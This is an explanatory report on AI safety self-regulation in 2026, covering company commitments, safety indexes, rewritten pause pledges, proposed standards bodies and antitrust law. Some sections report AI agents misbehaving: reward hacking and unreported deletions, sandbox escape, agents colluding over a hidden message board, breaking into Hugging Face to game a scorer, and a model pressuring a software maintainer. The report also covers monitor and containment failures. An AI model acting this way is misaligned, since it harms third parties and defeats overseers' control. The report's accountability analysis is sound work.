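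The setback may be much smaller, however. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

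Both descriptions of the delay could be right. A model can go on sale several weeks late while research on the next generation barely slows down, and the AI Futures Project estimated only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to consider, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months.

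Postponement is only part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. A company also has strong selfish reasons to pay for security, since the weights are among its most valuable property, but weaker ones to pay for protecting strangers from a misaligned model.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connects the jump to the announcement. But caution doesn't explain the whole rise. 정 reports that the announcement may have increased confidence in the company, but also that bargain hunters were probably buying after the price had fallen below its level at the 19 November flotation. Other technology shares also rose that day, including Alphabet's, by 7.4 per cent. Anthropic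 had also raised $81 billion by selling shares less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford a delay that a smaller developer might not survive.

Amodei argues that caution can pay through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he has found that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In terms of the investment condition, safety has financial value because it attracts better staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters. He also objects that a company leading by example encourages others to join it in racing towards superintelligence.

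Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reports that Amodei, besides setting an example, asked Congress to impose the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors. A company that wanted to be careful but feared losing customers would ask for this, but so might a company that wanted to keep its lead, so the request is weak evidence about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, pointing out that he was not worried enough to delay the flotation.

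Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post argued, using rough numbers, that if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and 60 per cent with someone else, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all believe this, they will all keep going.

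Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. An extension of several months would be much better evidence that the company will accept a serious loss for safety, because it could use up all of a typical lead.

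## Have companies kept their promises and caught their own failures?

Anthropic's delay was a single decision, and outsiders had to rely on the company's account of its own schedule. Researchers have also tried to check promises by scoring many companies against the same list. The scores vary widely, but most measure what a company publishes, which can be very different from how safe its models are.

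### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They used the wording of the commitments to split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any pairs they scored differently.

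The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Anthropic came second with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but 17 fits the company scores it reports.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had documented a programme for detecting disloyal insiders.

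A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. The companies had promised to protect weights, not to publish how they did it, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

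Some of the high scores are just as misleading. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that don't make models for generating them got the points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to promote them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even if the company undermined it elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

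The two scorers initially disagreed on about one case in four, largely because the promises were vague. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, so that difference means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by scorer disagreement.

A bigger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. A company that already attacked its own models to find flaws could keep a promise to do so without changing anything. The researchers suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they have done about it and what they changed. The White House accord provides for a roadmap of future work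 but not a report on past work.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more demanding promises, which twenty eventually signed. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. In extreme cases, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

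METR's list of twelve developers with a published framework suggests that about three in five signatories have kept the easiest of these promises, publishing a framework. This check is crude because it counts a thin policy the same as a thorough one and doesn't account for whether the company met the deadline. The promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds the company's limit is much harder for outsiders to check, because the company both sets the limit and runs the tests.

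### Two indexes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall results and three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

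| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
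| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. There are large gaps between the top three companies and the rest, and between what companies share and how well they have planned for extreme risks.

The grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, chosen by an organisation with strong views on AI safety, and on what companies are willing to tell that panel. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter edition. Answering gives the panel more evidence, which can raise or lower a company's grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual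 models perform in use.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only disclosure. Researchers from Stanford and other institutions scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. New indicators and newly scored companies, such as xAI, may explain part of the fall.

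xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, they shared no information about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks. The large frontier developers mostly landed in the middle. The index's authors suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

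According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company writing about itself can include facts that an outsider would not find. The index also shares two authors and much of its method with the study of the White House commitments, so the two are not independent evidence that disclosure is poor.

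These scores may reveal little about accidents. OpenAI, for example, came first in the study of the 2023 commitments and second in the safety index published in early July 2026. Within a week of the index's publication, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers.

### Measuring how models behave

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures model behavior, including reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each one cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

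| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so customers can't predict how a particular model will behave from a grade for its developer's policies. Anthropic's newer Opus model cheated less than a third as often as the older one, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating substantially.

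The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the best models is uncertain. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The first model would be much easier to fix.

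Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and has worked with OpenAI. It sensibly keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for others to check.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The institute counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an automated monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for cheating. The monitor can miss cases,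 so the institute treats its figures as minimums.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Anthropic's change was the most striking because its original promise was the clearest. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy, issued in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the industry, and added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

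Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could take the lead. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security standards without help.

Whether Anthropic is right about pausing depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose one careful developer has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and three careless ones have a 1.5 per cent chance each, for a total of about 5 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and the others grow bolder, so that each now has a 1.7 per cent chance, the total rises to 5.1 per cent. If their risk rises only to 1.6 per cent each, the total falls to 4.8 per cent and the pause was worthwhile. In this example, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in each careless developer's risk determines whether pausing helps,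 and the company that has to judge this loses money by pausing.

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

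These conditions make the clause better than unrestricted permission to weaken safeguards, and the reasoning behind it is understandable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help may mostly annoy honest customers. But the clause lets the most careless developer influence everyone else's standards, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. OpenAI is also most likely to weaken its safeguards when competition is fiercest, which is when a binding promise would be most useful.

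Both companies also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. An exception based on what rivals do is hard to reconcile with that promise. A company could say that a rival's release changes which risks count as intolerable, and nobody could prove it wrong, because the companies define "intolerable" themselves.

Companies that weaken a promise do not always behave worse afterwards. Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. Openly withdrawing a promise is also more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But customers, staff and governments that had relied on the old promise had no say in the change.

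### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of a company's own controls is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sealed environments without internet access. But they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. Agents found ways to leave messages for each other on the server and to send requests to the internet through it.

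An internal research model, comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attacks. Agents found Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally left public and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also attacked OpenAI and were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for part of its security monitoring.

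*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the flags properly. They didn't need the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce a flag for any task. The version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how flags were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

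Impossible tasks seem to have made things worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a few agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but none told OpenAI about it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A company therefore can't count on some agents to report the others.

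### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and it had already brought in the FBI by the time OpenAI connected the break-in to its own model, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, people and systems inside OpenAI had detected several signs of trouble.

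| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message on the package server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents moving through the network but let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests; agents rebuild the message board |
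| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it tells Hugging Face and the public |

The staff who saw the message board in May had the most important information, but the managers who dealt with the server crash in July did not know about it. They treated the crash as a security fault, repaired it and carried on. OpenAI would have prevented the attack if it had stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks earlier. It now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

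OpenAI also had tools that could have caught the agents, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It calculates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so they should do well on this case and may do worse on an attack that looks different.

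In another test, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around ExploitGym. That is a big improvement, but it may not be enough with so many agents. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be seven, and a single agent could have found and shared the login details.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) discusses whether OpenAI broke its own framework. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought that on a plain reading of the framework, the research model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires safeguards during development. OpenAI did not give Fortune a direct answer.

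This case is hard for any framework, because OpenAI ran the tests partly to find out how capable its models were and could not have known beforehand. It could still have contained the models as if they might be critical, as it later did with Astra.

### OpenAI's account and remedies

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. Besides isolating its training systems more strictly, it changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying which teams have to respond and who can stop or restart a run.

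The rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the alert was real and the staff on duty knew that agents had caused it. But it covers only the most severe alerts, so a person or program still has to recognise an alert as severe.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Gray Swan measured a low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is encouraging evidence that this kind of training can work. However, Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, which are very different from a week of unsupervised hacking.

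OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a 37-page technical report and giving METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work. METR and Redwood's report runs to 91 pages, and few companies in any industry let outsiders publish so much about a failure. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the agents' worst behaviour and leaves out the company's mistakes in May and June, as well as the later intrusion into its systems. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of those mistakes and the intrusion. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which might help explain why the agents went so far.

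Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own testing incidents in the following weeks, without an outsider pointing them out first. But they did so only after Hugging Face had gone public, so it is unclear how many of these cases would otherwise have become known.

### A failure in a government test

Outside testers can lose control of a model too. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents from the two companies took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that the targets were real people and organisations.

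The institute gave more detail in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the same model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. A company that tests a model's ethics by asking it questions could therefore be falsely reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

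The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the institute needed the containment and monitoring that OpenAI had lacked.

### Staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the resignation and the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and stayed. Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade but considered current models low-risk. Both think the danger is serious, so they may disagree mainly about whether the companies are handling it well.

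By early October, David Robinson had also left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken", according to the trade publication Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which provide much of the evidence outsiders use to score the company, so his criticism deserves attention. It would be more useful if it identified a specific finding that OpenAI had left out or softened.

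Resignations are hard to interpret. Departing employees know things that outsiders don't, but confidentiality often keeps them from giving details, and the public hears less from the many who are content to stay. Resignations also weaken the company's own checks. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose credibility, but also the people most likely to stop a dangerous test.

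A reorganisation can have a similar effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that under the old structure, one team was responsible for declaring that a model had become too dangerous, and everyone knew whom to blame if it didn't. But specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The missed warnings in May support both arguments, because the people closest to the agents saw the problem, but nobody with a clear duty to act heard about it.

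### Who noticed each failure

| Failure | Who noticed it first | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents sharing messages and reaching the internet | OpenAI staff, in May | OpenAI, in August |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later |
| The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI, in August |
| Claude models entering other organisations' systems | Anthropic | Anthropic, after the Hugging Face attack |
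| Unauthorised actions in the British tests | UK AI Security Institute | The institute |
| Weaker commitments to pause | Outside reviewers, comparing published policies | The Future of Life Institute and the press |

Under self-regulation, companies were fairly good at noticing problems inside their own networks, where only they could look, but bad at acting on them. Outsiders caught the failures that reached their own systems or that they could find by reading public documents or testing a model themselves.

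Nobody outside the companies knows how many failures fall into neither group. A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could, in principle, help. Suppose a company finds 20 serious incidents in a year's logs, and an inspector independently searches the same logs and finds 10. If the company had found five of the inspector's 10, it is probably catching about half of all incidents, so the total is around 40. If it had found nine of them, the total is closer to 22. The method underestimates the total if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, as they might if both relied on the same monitoring software.

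An estimate like this requires a year of logs and an inspector allowed to search all of them. OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts, most of them from a single week, are the most that any frontier developer is known to have shared after an incident.

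## Can an industry police its own members?

An industry association, instead of the government, could employ the inspectors who search AI developers' logs, and companies might trust them with secrets they would never show a rival. American stockbrokers and nuclear power companies have associations with such inspectors, and a member that does badly can lose money or even its business. AI companies also have associations and joint pledges, but none gives anyone that much power over a member.

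### Joint bodies and pledges

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, the forum identifies good safety practices, supports research, and helps companies, governments and academics share information. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a single warning can protect several products. But the forum doesn't approve its members' models and has announced no fines, and a company that left or lost its membership could keep selling the same products.

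In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Each promised to appoint someone to lead its safety work, attack its models to find flaws before every release or update, and protect its data. Each also promised to test its infrastructure for weaknesses, tell the public what its models can and cannot do, and study the risks of agents and robots.

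The Chinese text's promise to test updates goes further than the American commitments of 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any already on sale. The Chinese text is otherwise just as loose. Each company defines its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and there is no deadline, shared test or penalty. The text makes signatories "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but gives those stakeholders no way to complain.

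The Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 provide a rough check on whether companies kept the pledge. Three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), scored poorly on sharing information, although they had promised openness. But Chinese ministries guide the alliance, and a company may worry more about disappointing them than about breaking the pledge.

### How FINRA controls stockbrokers

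In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

Brokers obey FINRA mainly because they have to belong to it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to close that business. FINRA's examiners visit firms and can demand their records. If they find a breach, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most new FINRA rules before they take effect.

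The fines can be large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly because its systems failed during a market panic.

FINRA has also missed enormous frauds. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment-advice business largely outside their authority. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly did not exist. An AI industry body that examined only public releases could miss serious problems in the same way, since some of the worst incidents so far have involved models that companies were still testing.

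### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In an essay quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026), Hassabis called for a "federally overseen public-private partnership" or something similar. The body would test the most capable models before release. According to SiliconANGLE, industry would supply most of the money and computing power, while independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

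The heads of the other two leading companies had different models in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them:

| Proposal | Model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency can block a release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | FINRA | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of selling in the United States |
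| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum certifies companies and countries, and can limit access to models and markets |

All three plans gave governments a role. By mid-September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against such a standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,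 which summarises a 24 September report in the technology publication The Information.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the replacement, a body without government oversight tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As 李 explains, it would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also certify auditors and decide what companies must do to honour their earlier voluntary promises. Certifying auditors could improve the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

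The September plan copies FINRA's rule-writing but leaves out most of what makes brokers follow the rules. No law would require a company to join. The planners had not settled the terms of membership, and they expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments. The authority's enforcement powers were also undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). With no equivalent of the SEC, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

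The planners also had to decide whether the body would test models itself. Some of them thought the federal testing centre had too little money to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. The people they considered for jobs included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, though they had not yet approached everyone on the list. A respected director could make it embarrassing for a company to ignore the body's findings, but couldn't force it to act on them.

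Smaller companies worry that self-regulation will favor large ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint is reasonable if the founding companies write tests that only companies of their size can afford. Suppose a full assessment costs $5 million. That is 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year, but 10% for one with $50 million. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would solve most of this problem, but the founding companies would still control what the tests measure.

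A seat on the board would give smaller companies some influence. Mark's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would give every member company a seat and add independent directors approved by a supervising agency. He answers the objection that companies would capture the body by arguing that they already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. This is a fair reply for a body with a supervising agency, but it doesn't help the September plan, which has none.

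Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants a duty to fix the problems testers find and a clear division of responsibility for fixing them.

### The antitrust problem

Some kinds of cooperation are risky under American law because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few agreements, such as fixing prices or sharing out customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies three worries for AI developers: agreeing to produce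 less, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information.

Two companies that sell brake inspection cameras could probably agree on a common test for missed cracks, because customers benefit from comparing the results. They would have a much weaker antitrust defence if they agreed not to launch better cameras before June. An agreement between AI developers to slow down resembles the agreement to delay a launch. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of this antitrust problem, and quotes a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

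Good intentions may not be enough to justify an industry's rules for its own members. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument because a group of competitors may not decide for the public that competition is harmful.

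Gomez's fear of a cartel has precedents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying pollution controls through an agreement to share research on them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Companies can also abuse a standards body. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to keep a rival plastic product out of its code. They won the vote narrowly, and the Supreme Court later ruled that they could be liable under antitrust law.

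On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is from 12 September, when Amodei published his call to pace the frontier and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the employees' statement of July 2026. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

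They accept that a company may slow down on its own. By that reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay in November would be lawful, but a promise to delay only if Google did the same might not be.

Their case has weaknesses. Courts usually want evidence that companies agreed to carry out an idea, not just that several people said they liked it. The July statement asked the government to act, and companies are generally free to lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition.

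Lawsuits can still discourage cooperation because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In a hypothetical case, ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court decides that an illegal slowdown made the service 5 per cent less valuable for six months. Their loss would be $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million. A real court might find it impossible to estimate the value of a model that nobody built. Large AI companies could afford to pay $180 million, but their lawyers would probably still advise them not to attend further meetings.

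Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both are right, but about different kinds of work. Companies can already publish incident reports, improve their own security and hire auditors, and a common test carries fairly little antitrust risk if anyone can use it. A binding joint limit on training carries more, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging".

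Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to protect useful cooperation. For instance, the Justice Department can send companies a letter saying in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. The letter would reassure them about prosecutors but would not stop private customers from suing, so full protection would need an act of Congress. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards body must pay if it notifies the authorities of its work, but the companies that take part do not get the same protection.

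Government oversight can also help protect an industry's self-regulation from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. When the AI companies dropped federal oversight, they gave up this possible legal defence as well as the means to enforce their rules.

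### Chemical plants after Bhopal

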